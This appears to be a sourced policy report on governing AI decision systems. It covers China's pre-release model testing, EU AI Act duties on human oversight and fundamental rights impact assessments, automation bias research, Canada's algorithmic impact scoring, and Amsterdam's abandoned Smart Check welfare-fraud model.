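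Foreign brands have brought AI features to the Chinese market by working with Chinese developers. In July 2026 Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed a filing for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones, according to 李's *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen model will supply some of these features. In November Apple completed a further filing for tablets and laptops, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Samsung's phone AI was in the July group of filings, and several of its flagship phones will carry MiniCPM, a small Chinese model, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). These cases show that a foreign-owned company can complete a filing, but not that an American model can pass. Apple and Samsung evidently found it easier to use Chinese models.

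### How much the checks catch

An importer's check should stop a seller who has no documents, but it is much less likely to catch false ones. There is little direct evidence about importers, though Europe's experience with medical devices suggests that relying on documents is risky.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone but recorded that it had used an approved gel. A German certification body, TÜV Rheinland, inspected the company's quality system for years, and the implants kept their CE mark. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the certification body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the company's business records, although it had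 to act on evidence of a problem. EU law now requires unannounced audits of makers of higher-risk devices.

TÜV Rheinland had expert staff and access to the factory. An importer of AI systems may have neither technical staff nor access to the model, and it earns money only if the sale goes ahead. If the CV sorter's provider believes the system is fair, its documents will meet the requirements and the importer will find nothing wrong. The check probably helps most by ensuring that European regulators and courts have someone within reach when a fault appears later.

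The Chinese check can catch faults that the company missed or hid, because officials see the system's answers. It seems effective at controlling political speech. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's and Alibaba's, kept strictly to official narratives when asked the same sensitive questions in Chinese from accounts in New York. This doesn't prove that the check caused the result, since developers also face penalties after release.

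There is less reason to trust the test on other hazards. The *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Telecomlive describes agencies that coach companies to pass, and a model prepared this way may do better on the expected questions than on real users' requests. The second phase of the 2026 campaign found sexual content in conversations with AI agents on several platforms, though it isn't clear whether those platforms had passed the test. None of the 31 risk types explicitly covers help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, although an official could count these as threats to national security. The test guarantees only 40 questions on accuracy, and internal tools such as CV sorters are not tested.

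A country with few technical staff can test a model's outputs without copying China's list of forbidden topics. Before considering a medical chatbot, a health ministry could require the supplier to provide accounts with and without filters. A few nurses and pharmacists could then spend a week asking the chatbot about local medicines.

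## Human oversight of automated decisions

Checks before release miss some faults, so a hospital or benefits agency also needs people who can understand, override or stop an AI system while it is in use. The usual term for this is human oversight, and it covers three different jobs:

- approving each decision, as when a caseworker reads every recommended refusal before it goes out
- supervising many decisions, as when a manager watches a stream of automatic payments and steps in if something looks wrong
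- being able to stop the system altogether

Someone who approves each decision can correct individual mistakes but may never notice that the system refuses too many claimants from one district. A manager who watches the totals might notice that pattern but miss the individual mistakes. China's instructions for government offices let models only assist staff, which in effect requires a person to approve each decision. The EU and ASEAN texts leave more choice.

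### What the EU requires

Article 26(2) of the AI Act, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. At the Lisbon hospital, a recruiter would need the competence to judge a nurse's CV, training in the CV sorter's weaknesses, and the authority to shortlist someone the tool ranked low. She would also need support, which presumably includes enough time. The Act sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload.

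What the recruiter can do also depends on what the Warsaw firm built. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, and it must describe them in the instructions for use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseers to:

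- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button

Suppose the CV sorter shows the recruiter only the 50 highest-ranked applicants. She can turn down any of them, but she never sees the application of a good nurse ranked 300th, so she can't reconsider it. The hospital can organise its staff as it likes, but this doesn't help if the product has no screen for rejected applications. The hospital needs to ask whether it has one before buying.

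Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. EU data protection law separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, Article 14 does require two competent people to each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person wrongly accepts 30% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 9%. But if the same high confidence score misleads both of them, the figure could be close to 30%.

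Article 4, on staff training, requires less but applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. It originally required them to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level of AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Since the 2026 amendment, they only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union's lawmakers explain in a recital that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

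A hospital arguably complies with the new Article 4 if it offers its staff a short online course, even if few of them finish it. It wouldn't comply with Article 26(2) if the recruiter who oversees the CV sorter hadn't finished the course and had no other training. Until the high-risk duties start, though, the hospital has only the softer duty under Article 4.

### ASEAN's three levels

ASEAN's 2024 guide asks deployers to choose between three levels of human involvement.

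| Level | Who decides | Example in the guide | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person, using the system's recommendation | A doctor who makes the diagnosis after seeing a prediction | High risk; some medium risk |
| Human-over-the-loop | The system, while a person watches and can intervene | A driver who keeps their hands on the wheel of a self-driving car | Some medium risk |
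| Human-out-of-the-loop | The system, with no option to override it | A shop's product recommendations | Minimal risk |

The deployer assesses risk by estimating how likely the system is to harm people and how severely. A person should generally make the decision when both likelihood and severity are high, but the system can run almost alone when both are low. The guide is less definite about mixed cases, such as a system that very rarely fails but could kill someone when it does. It recommends tight human control when either the severity or the probability of harm is high, but does not always specify the level of control.

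Deployers can also consider whether harm is reversible, whether the person affected can seek redress and whether human involvement is feasible. The guide gives high-speed financial trading as an example where human involvement is not feasible, because nobody could approve each trade in time. This is realistic, but a deployer could also use it as an excuse to remove human reviewers from a system that works too fast for them. A slower system might be better if the decisions are about people's benefits rather than share trades.

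The EU's high-risk rules don't allow anything like the lowest level of human involvement in ASEAN's guide, because overseers must normally be able to override the system. But one person may supervise many automated decisions, including some that the guide would probably recommend a person make individually.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms. A caseworker makes an error of omission if she fails to act because the system raised no alert, and an error of commission if she follows bad advice despite contrary evidence in front of her. ASEAN's guide warns of the same "rubber stamping risk", in which a reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct recommendations may approve a wrong one too. People who must approve each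 action of an AI agent are likely to face a similar problem.

Professional experience reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. In another experiment, recruiters given a high-quality AI system read CVs less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one. Upgrading the CV sorter could therefore make the Lisbon recruiter worse at catching its mistakes.

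People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it came from a machine. The same reviewer can make both mistakes, so telling staff to be more sceptical of the system may just replace one kind of error with the other.

### Experiments with professionals and pooled results

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game that measured whether they repaid money entrusted to them. These people served as the applicants for jobs and loans. The researchers then trained models to predict the applicants' results. The "generic" models, which used gender and nationality among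 other things, favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

In 2023, researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with recommendations from a fair or generic model. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

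The warning made little difference, and participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans, but with the generic model their choices discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it to choose the kinds of applicant they preferred.

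Even so, participants followed both models only weakly. When a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants followed the recommendations enough to pass on the model's prejudice, but not enough to earn more than they did without AI.

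A pair of profiles on a screen is much simpler than a real job application, and the AIs were simple statistical models, not language models. Participants got no feedback on whether their choices had turned out well, though employers often get little either. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

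It takes more than one experiment to show whether review generally improves decisions. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and both together. They measured differences in performance using Hedges' *g*, which is expressed in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

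How well people and AI performed together depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the combination beat either one alone when the person was better than the AI (*g* = +0.46), but fell well short of the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example of the second case, in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. People weren't good at judging when to trust the system.

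Most of those systems were older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). More capable AI hasn't made people better at supervising it, at least in these experiments. Many of the models were probably much weaker than those on sale in December 2026, because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear.

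Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations of people and AI got better results when each handled different parts of a task. People gained more from the AI, compared with working alone, when it explained its output. These associations come from very different experiments and don't prove that dividing the work or adding explanations caused the improvement. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers made only small checks, so some of the underlying figures may be wrong.

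Whether combining human judgment with AI improves accuracy depends partly on what the deployer uses now. If a benefits agency relies on caseworkers alone, adding AI recommendations will probably improve its average accuracy. If it already has a system that is more accurate than its caseworkers, having them review every decision may reduce accuracy. But the experiments behind these predictions mostly measure average performance, and an agency may reasonably accept a slightly worse average if its reviewers prevent the few errors that would leave someone homeless.

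### Review in public offices

Most experiments leave out the backlogs and managers found in real offices. In 2014 Poland introduced a system at job centres in almost 350 towns and cities that sorted unemployed people into three categories, using 24 pieces of information about each. The category determined what help a person could apply for, and the people in the lowest one, roughly 30% of the total, were offered little. The system was supposed to be advisory, and clerks could refuse its result.

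According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that clerks overrode Poland's system for profiling unemployed people in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. Many clerks left the decision to the computer, while others treated its result as one part of a broader assessment.

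A low override rate suggests weak oversight only if the system makes mistakes, and this one was far from perfect. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres considered the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed, so clerks must have approved many results they had little faith in. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the lowest category. The Constitutional Court's 2018 ruling, along with criticism from auditors and campaigners, led the government to scrap the system.

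Staff in some offices use their own judgement when they read automated risk scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. A wrong score may therefore do little damage if it falls in the middle of the range, but could strongly affect a family if it falls at either end.

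Frequent overrides aren't necessarily a good sign. Green cites evidence that American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention, and that they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. He also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. An agency can't tell these cases apart from override rates alone, so it also needs to know how many of the overrides were right.

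### When review helps and when it harms

Suppose a benefits agency's assistant makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewers correct a share *c* of the 50 errors, but they also wrongly reverse a share *r* of the 950 correct recommendations. The number of wrong decisions after review is:

50 × (1 − *c*) + 950 × *r*

If 5% of a model's recommendations are wrong, there are 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one. Human review then reduces the number of errors only if reviewers correct wrong recommendations at more than 19 times the rate at which they reverse correct ones. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors, for example, add more errors than they remove if they reverse more than about 3% of the correct recommendations.

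| Reviewers | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations reversed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Careful (*c* = 60%, *r* = 2%) | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| Rubber-stamping (*c* = 10%, *r* = 0%) | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Overconfident (*c* = 60%, *r* = 10%) | 30 | 95 | 115 |

The overconfident reviewers are as good at spotting errors as the careful ones, yet they more than double the number of wrong decisions. The reviewers who rubber-stamp recommendations do slightly more good than harm, but perhaps not enough to justify their salaries. If the agency's staff overrode 1 in 100 recommendations, as Polish clerks did, they would make only ten changes. Even if all ten were right, 40 of the 50 errors would remain.

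The required ratio depends on how accurate the system is. If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, *c* would only have to be more than four times *r*. If ten were wrong, it would have to be more than 99 times *r*. Review therefore helps most when the system is often wrong, and becomes harder to do well as the system improves.

Errors often differ in seriousness, which a simple count ignores. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are refusals, and the agency considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful payment. The overconfident reviewers cause 95 wrongful payments, but they also prevent 30 wrongful refusals, which is equivalent to preventing 150 wrongful payments, so their work is worthwhile on this measure. An agency that cares most about wrongful refusals might also have staff review only recommended refusals and let recommended approvals take effect without review.

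Reviewers can also do better if they look at fewer cases. Suppose the agency can pick out 100 doubtful recommendations that contain 30 of the 50 errors. If the overconfident reviewers see only these, they correct 18 errors and wrongly reverse seven correct recommendations. This leaves 39 wrong decisions, the same number as when careful reviewers read all 1,000. Reviewers also have more time for each case, since 33 hours allows two minutes each for 1,000 cases but 20 minutes each for 100. However, nobody sees the other 20 errors, so the agency should also check a random sample of the recommendations it considers safe.

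All this assumes that reviewers' mistakes affect people at random. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment they didn't, because participants' own preferences affected whom they chose. A review process could reduce total errors while increasing those that affect one nationality.

### Does oversight legitimise bad systems?

Green thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on public-sector algorithms and found three approaches. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some required that people have discretion over the result, and some called for "meaningful" oversight. He argues that none of these reliably protects people:

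1. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid with a nominal human approver.
2. People with discretion are bad at telling good recommendations from bad ones, so they tend to override the wrong ones.
3. Policies on meaningful oversight don't define it, and what they ask for, such as explanations and attention to all the relevant facts, either doesn't help much or is very hard to achieve.

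Green concludes that if everyone wrongly assumes that oversight works, the promise of a human reviewer makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system it couldn't otherwise defend. When the system then harms someone, he argues, the blame falls on the caseworker who clicked "approve", although senior officials chose the system and vendors built it. His example is a case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court had serious concerns about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, but still let judges use it in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion.

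Green argues that an agency should improve or stop using a system so unreliable that people must constantly correct it. He proposes requiring agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to give evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The justification would be public, and the agency couldn't use the system until it had passed a democratic review.

One reply is that much of the evidence comes from people working in poor conditions. Poland's clerks had too little time and feared their supervisors, and better management could have changed both. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same Polish system, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affected how well staff could oversee it, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human attention. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight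 of automated decision-making* (2025) lists conditions for effective oversight, including training and support for operators, explainable decisions, a clear interface, and operators with the right expertise and intentions.

Oversight may also be worth having for reasons other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, identifies accountability as another purpose, because assigning oversight to a particular person makes someone answerable for the result. A rejected claimant can argue with a caseworker. But holding the caseworker answerable is fair only if she has real power over the decision. If she has two minutes per case and a manager who punishes overrides, her role is mainly to take the blame for decisions she could do little to change.

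The reply shows that oversight can fail for reasons an employer could fix, but not that fixing them would be enough. Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system, and others in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. The latter finding doesn't necessarily contradict *AutoAnalysis*, where results were better with explanations. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people follow it more often will improve their average performance, even if they also follow more of its mistakes. But the explanation could do harm if a reviewer's job is to catch those mistakes.

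Green's demand for evidence seems justified whichever side is right about how good oversight can become. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign suitable people to oversight, but doesn't require them to show that those people catch errors. An agency could test this fairly cheaply by adding old cases with known answers to the reviewers' queue, some with deliberately wrong recommendations. It could then count how many errors the reviewers catch and how many correct recommendations they reverse. It would have to keep these cases separate from real payments. If its reviewers caught only 10% of the errors, the agency could give them fewer cases and more time, or stop telling claimants that a human check protects them.

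## Impact assessments before use

Before an AI system affects anyone's claim, a benefits agency should work out how its caseworkers will catch the system's errors. It can do this in an impact assessment, which is written before the system is used and covers whom the system may harm, how, and what the deployer will do about it.

Two other documents overlap with the impact assessment. One is the risk file that the provider of a high-risk system keeps. The Warsaw firm would record there how its CV sorter might fail for a typical customer, but it can't know that the Lisbon hospital will choose a very high cut-off score. The other is the data protection assessment, which EU law requires when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It starts with why the hospital needs the data, who sees it and how the hospital keeps it safe. A hospital could handle every CV lawfully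 and securely and still turn away good nurses with Brazilian diplomas, and a thorough data protection assessment would cover that danger too.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of a listed high-risk system. The duty applies to:

- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services
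- anyone who uses AI to score people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance

Systems for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, are exempt. The duty starts with the other rules for listed uses, on 2 December 2027.

Whether a CV sorter needs an assessment therefore depends on who uses it. A public hospital must do one, and a private hospital probably must too if it provides public healthcare, although the article doesn't define "public service". A supermarket doesn't have to, even if it rejects far more applicants than either hospital. A private bank must assess its credit model but not its CV sorter.

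The assessment has six elements. The examples show what an agency with a benefits assistant might write.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The assistant reads each claim and recommends approval or refusal, and a caseworker decides |
| How long and how often | Every working day for two years |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Claimants and their children, including recent migrants |
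| The specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information | Wrongful refusal of people with foreign documents |
| How human oversight will work, following the provider's instructions | A caseworker reads the whole file before any refusal |
| What happens if the harm occurs, including internal responsibility and complaints | A named manager can suspend the assistant, and claimants can ask for a new decision |

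The agency must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems. It doesn't need the regulator's approval, and Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the agency must give up its plan. An agency that predicted many wrongful refusals and described a good complaints procedure would arguably have complied, although discrimination law would still apply to its use of the system.

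In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider. This makes sense if two neighbouring towns use the same assistant in the same way. It is riskier for the Lisbon hospital to adopt the Warsaw firm's assessment, because the firm may never have considered Brazilian diplomas. The deployer must update the information if it believes something has changed.

The 2026 amendment relaxed the rule on overlap with data protection assessments. Previously, if a data protection assessment already met some of the requirements, the rights assessment had to "complement" it. Now the deployer may refer to the relevant sections or copy them into the rights assessment. This saves work, but sections on data security won't identify the people who might wrongly lose their benefits.

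The AI Office must provide a template questionnaire, including through an automated tool. The Commission planned to issue it with guidelines during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) had already set out key elements for such a template.

### Voluntary methods in ASEAN and Africa

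The ASEAN guide's risk assessment template is a self-assessment questionnaire organised around the guide's four areas: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations, and communication with the people concerned. A bank could discover by filling it in that nobody is responsible for its credit model. But the template mostly covers whether the bank has sound procedures, so the bank would have to add its own questions about which borrowers the model might wrongly reject.

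The African Union's strategy recommends UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, which is mainly for public bodies that buy AI systems. Its first question is whether AI is a proportionate way to achieve the aim. It then covers principles such as fairness, safety and human oversight. The first question may be the most valuable part for an importing country, because a ministry that considers it before inviting bids can still decide to hire more caseworkers instead.

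### How Canada turns answers into duties

Canada's federal government gives each assessment a score, and the score decides which safeguards a department needs. Its rules cover systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, whether the department built or bought them. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* works as follows:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. They cover the project, system, algorithm, decision, impact and data.
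2. It answers 41 questions about consultation and safeguards, worth up to 77 points.
3. If it gets at least 80% of the points for safeguards, it deducts 15% from its risk score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.
4. It divides the result by 169 to get a percentage. Up to 25% is level 1 (little to no impact), up to 50% level 2 (moderate), up to 75% level 3 (high) and anything above that level 4 (very high).

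For example, a project with 90 risk points (53% of the maximum) is at level 3. If it has 62 points for safeguards, its risk score falls to 76.5 (45%) and it drops to level 2, but with 61 points it would stay at level 3.

Projects at levels 2 to 4 need a review by outside experts, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. One project in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* had 30 risk points and was level 1, so it needed no expert review or advance notice to the people affected, and it could make decisions without direct human involvement.

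Some features of the scoring are questionable. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about impact. A project with every impact point and no others would score 31% and count as moderate. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On risk questions, a department that knows little about a system it bought may therefore get a lower score than one that investigated it.

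Departments must complete the assessment when design begins and again before launch, and must publish the final version. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, assessed a system that supports decisions on disability benefits, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the immigration department's published assessment of a system that sorts visa applications from abroad by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Officers make all refusals and final decisions. The system was rated level 2, and the department described its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the 65 risk questions required a long written answer, and many of the documents on safeguards were not public.

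The score triggered an outside review by Canada's National Research Council. The reviewers praised the simple method, a decision tree, but recommended trying more complex ones. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. This was a reasonable choice, but it doesn't show that the assessment made applicants safer.

Das and colleagues also read Reddit discussions in which applicants compared waiting times and tried to guess why officers had refused them. One applicant wanted her parents to visit before she gave birth. The posts suggest that delay itself can cause harm, which the questionnaire handles poorly. An applicant whom the system sends to a slower queue may miss a birth or a job even if an officer eventually approves the visa. The posts can't show that the sorting system caused any delay, because applicants never see it at work and Reddit users aren't a representative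 sample.

### Do assessments change decisions?

The duty in Article 27 has not begun, so there is no record yet of how it works in practice. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) describes a January 2026 report on protecting rights under the Act, for which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed AI developers, vendors and users. Interviews held before the duty begins can't show what completed assessments achieve.

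*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 pilots of a similar Dutch assessment, held in 2023 at Dutch organisations, mostly government bodies. In each pilot, three to twenty people, such as lawyers, data specialists and managers, took part in about five hours of guided discussion. Sceptical participants thought better of the method afterwards, and some discussions raised ethical problems serious enough that the project was sent back to the people responsible for it.

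Straatman and colleagues also warn that organisations could treat the assessment as a box to tick. In the pilots, some organisations hadn't decided who would receive the document or whether it would inform a decision to go ahead, and others didn't know when an answer was good enough. The participants were volunteers and had outside moderators, so an office that completes Article 27's questionnaire on its own will probably learn less.

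A newspaper article influenced a city project in San José, California, more than an impact assessment did. The city was testing cameras on a municipal vehicle that could detect potholes, illegal dumping, tents and vehicles in which people lived. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) describe how their organisation was helping residents assess the project when *The Guardian* reported on it. Residents had already raised many of the same concerns, including that the city might use the system to punish homeless people. After the public reaction to the article, the city dropped the detection of tents and lived-in vehicles and turned to road safety.

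Young and Kneese's account is more credible because they have no obvious reason to play down their own organisation's work. The assessment was of some use, since residents named road safety as a priority during it. But nothing obliged the city to act on what they said until ignoring them became embarrassing.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair welfare model, which it called Smart Check. It had reason to be careful because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which officials, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The city gave reporters several versions of Smart Check and data on its results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project.

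Caseworkers in Amsterdam review each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check would choose which applications to investigate, and the city hoped it would flag fewer people but find more errors. In one document, the city predicted savings of €2.4 million a year.

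The safeguards were extensive:

- The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode.
- Its design let staff see how each characteristic affected a score.
- The city carried out a data protection assessment, an AI impact assessment and the same rights assessment that the Dutch pilots used, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*.
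- One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision. Staff would have training and instructions to guard against automation bias.
- The city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of which approved.

Comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member group that included welfare recipients and their advocates, led the city to remove some characteristics, including age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued the experiment despite this objection.

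The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. In its first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they tended to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. It then changed how much weight different past cases had in training. In new tests, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often and was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

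A live pilot followed, from April to July 2023 according to the register. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, which a person also reviewed. It flagged more applicants than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding those who needed investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. The reporters found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city hadn't checked for. The bias may have changed because the training data covered only people whom staff had chosen to investigate, whereas the pilot covered ordinary applicants.

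The project's staff wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 and later said he would have found such a biased system very difficult to justify. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

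The pilot stopped Smart Check where the assessments on paper had not, because it compared the model with caseworkers on real applications and the city was willing to accept a bad result. Earlier work may have helped by making staff look for bias. But even with its own developers and full access to the model, the city hadn't foreseen which groups the model would treat unfairly. A hospital that buys a finished system would be less likely to foresee this.

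### Assessing a system after choosing it

Critics can reasonably object that a deployer assesses a system it has already decided to buy, using information from the seller. Article 27 requires the assessment before deployment but not before purchase, so the agency may already have signed a contract, announced the project and promised savings. The seller supplies the instructions and risk information, and may also supply an assessment to rely on. A manager who chose the system is also unlikely to conclude that the choice was a mistake.

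Research on government impact assessments in general supports part of this objection. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review, reports that several studies criticised assessments for coming after the key policy decisions, though few recorded the actual timing. In one study, some health assessment results never reached decision-makers because the work wasn't finished in time.

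An agency that buys a system still has important choices to make. It can change the cut-off score, exclude some kinds of claim, give caseworkers more time or start with one office. It also knows its claimants better than the seller does. Sellers can help, too. In the Dutch pilots, outside developers answered technical questions and helped officials understand their systems better, although several said they would have to charge for the time.

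Governments can also fix problems of timing and access. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) requires departments that use proprietary software to keep the right to test it for audits and investigations, and the right to let outsiders examine it. A deployer elsewhere could put similar rights in its contract and finish a first assessment before signing. Assessments therefore need not be useless, but Article 27 as it stands lets a deployer complete them late and depend heavily on the seller.

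There are too few cases to say with much confidence which features matter most. Publication seems to help when people outside the organisation are ready to use what they learn. San José changed course under public pressure, and city staff thought an earlier, public assessment could have answered some of the criticism. Article 27 itself requires deployers only to notify the regulator, though public authorities must also put a summary in the EU's database.

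Deloitte approved Smart Check, but people living on welfare opposed it and were right about the danger of bias. Reviewers should probably include people the system could harm as well as technical experts. Their power may still be limited, as Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise.

The power to refuse a system seems more important than publication or review, which only matter if someone can act on them. Before a trial, an agency could decide which results would make it stop, and give the decision to stop to someone who didn't choose the system and wouldn't be embarrassed by cancelling it.

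## Notices, labels and public registers

Welfare recipients in Amsterdam could oppose Smart Check because the city consulted their council about it. Most people never hear about the systems that sort their applications or claims, so they can't object to them. Laws address this with four kinds of disclosure.

| Disclosure | Who receives it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system is in use | The person it affects | Ask questions, object or go elsewhere |
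| Label on generated content | Anyone who sees, hears or reads it | Decide how far to believe it |
| Explanation after a decision | The person who received the decision | Challenge it |
| Public register | Anyone, but mainly journalists, lawyers, researchers and auditors | Find systems and investigate them |

### Notices and explanations in the EU

Article 26 of the AI Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, requires two notices about high-risk systems. Employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using such a system at the workplace. Deployers that use a system for one of the Act's listed purposes, to make or support decisions about people, must tell those people that they are subject to it. If the Lisbon hospital used AI to help choose which nurses to promote, it would have to inform its staff beforehand. It would also have to tell outside applicants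 about its CV sorter.

The notice to applicants can be very short, arguably one line on the application form. Article 26 sets no deadline for it, and the deployer doesn't have to describe how the system works or offer a human alternative. A nurse who wants the job will probably apply anyway, so the notice mainly gives her something to ask about if the hospital rejects her.

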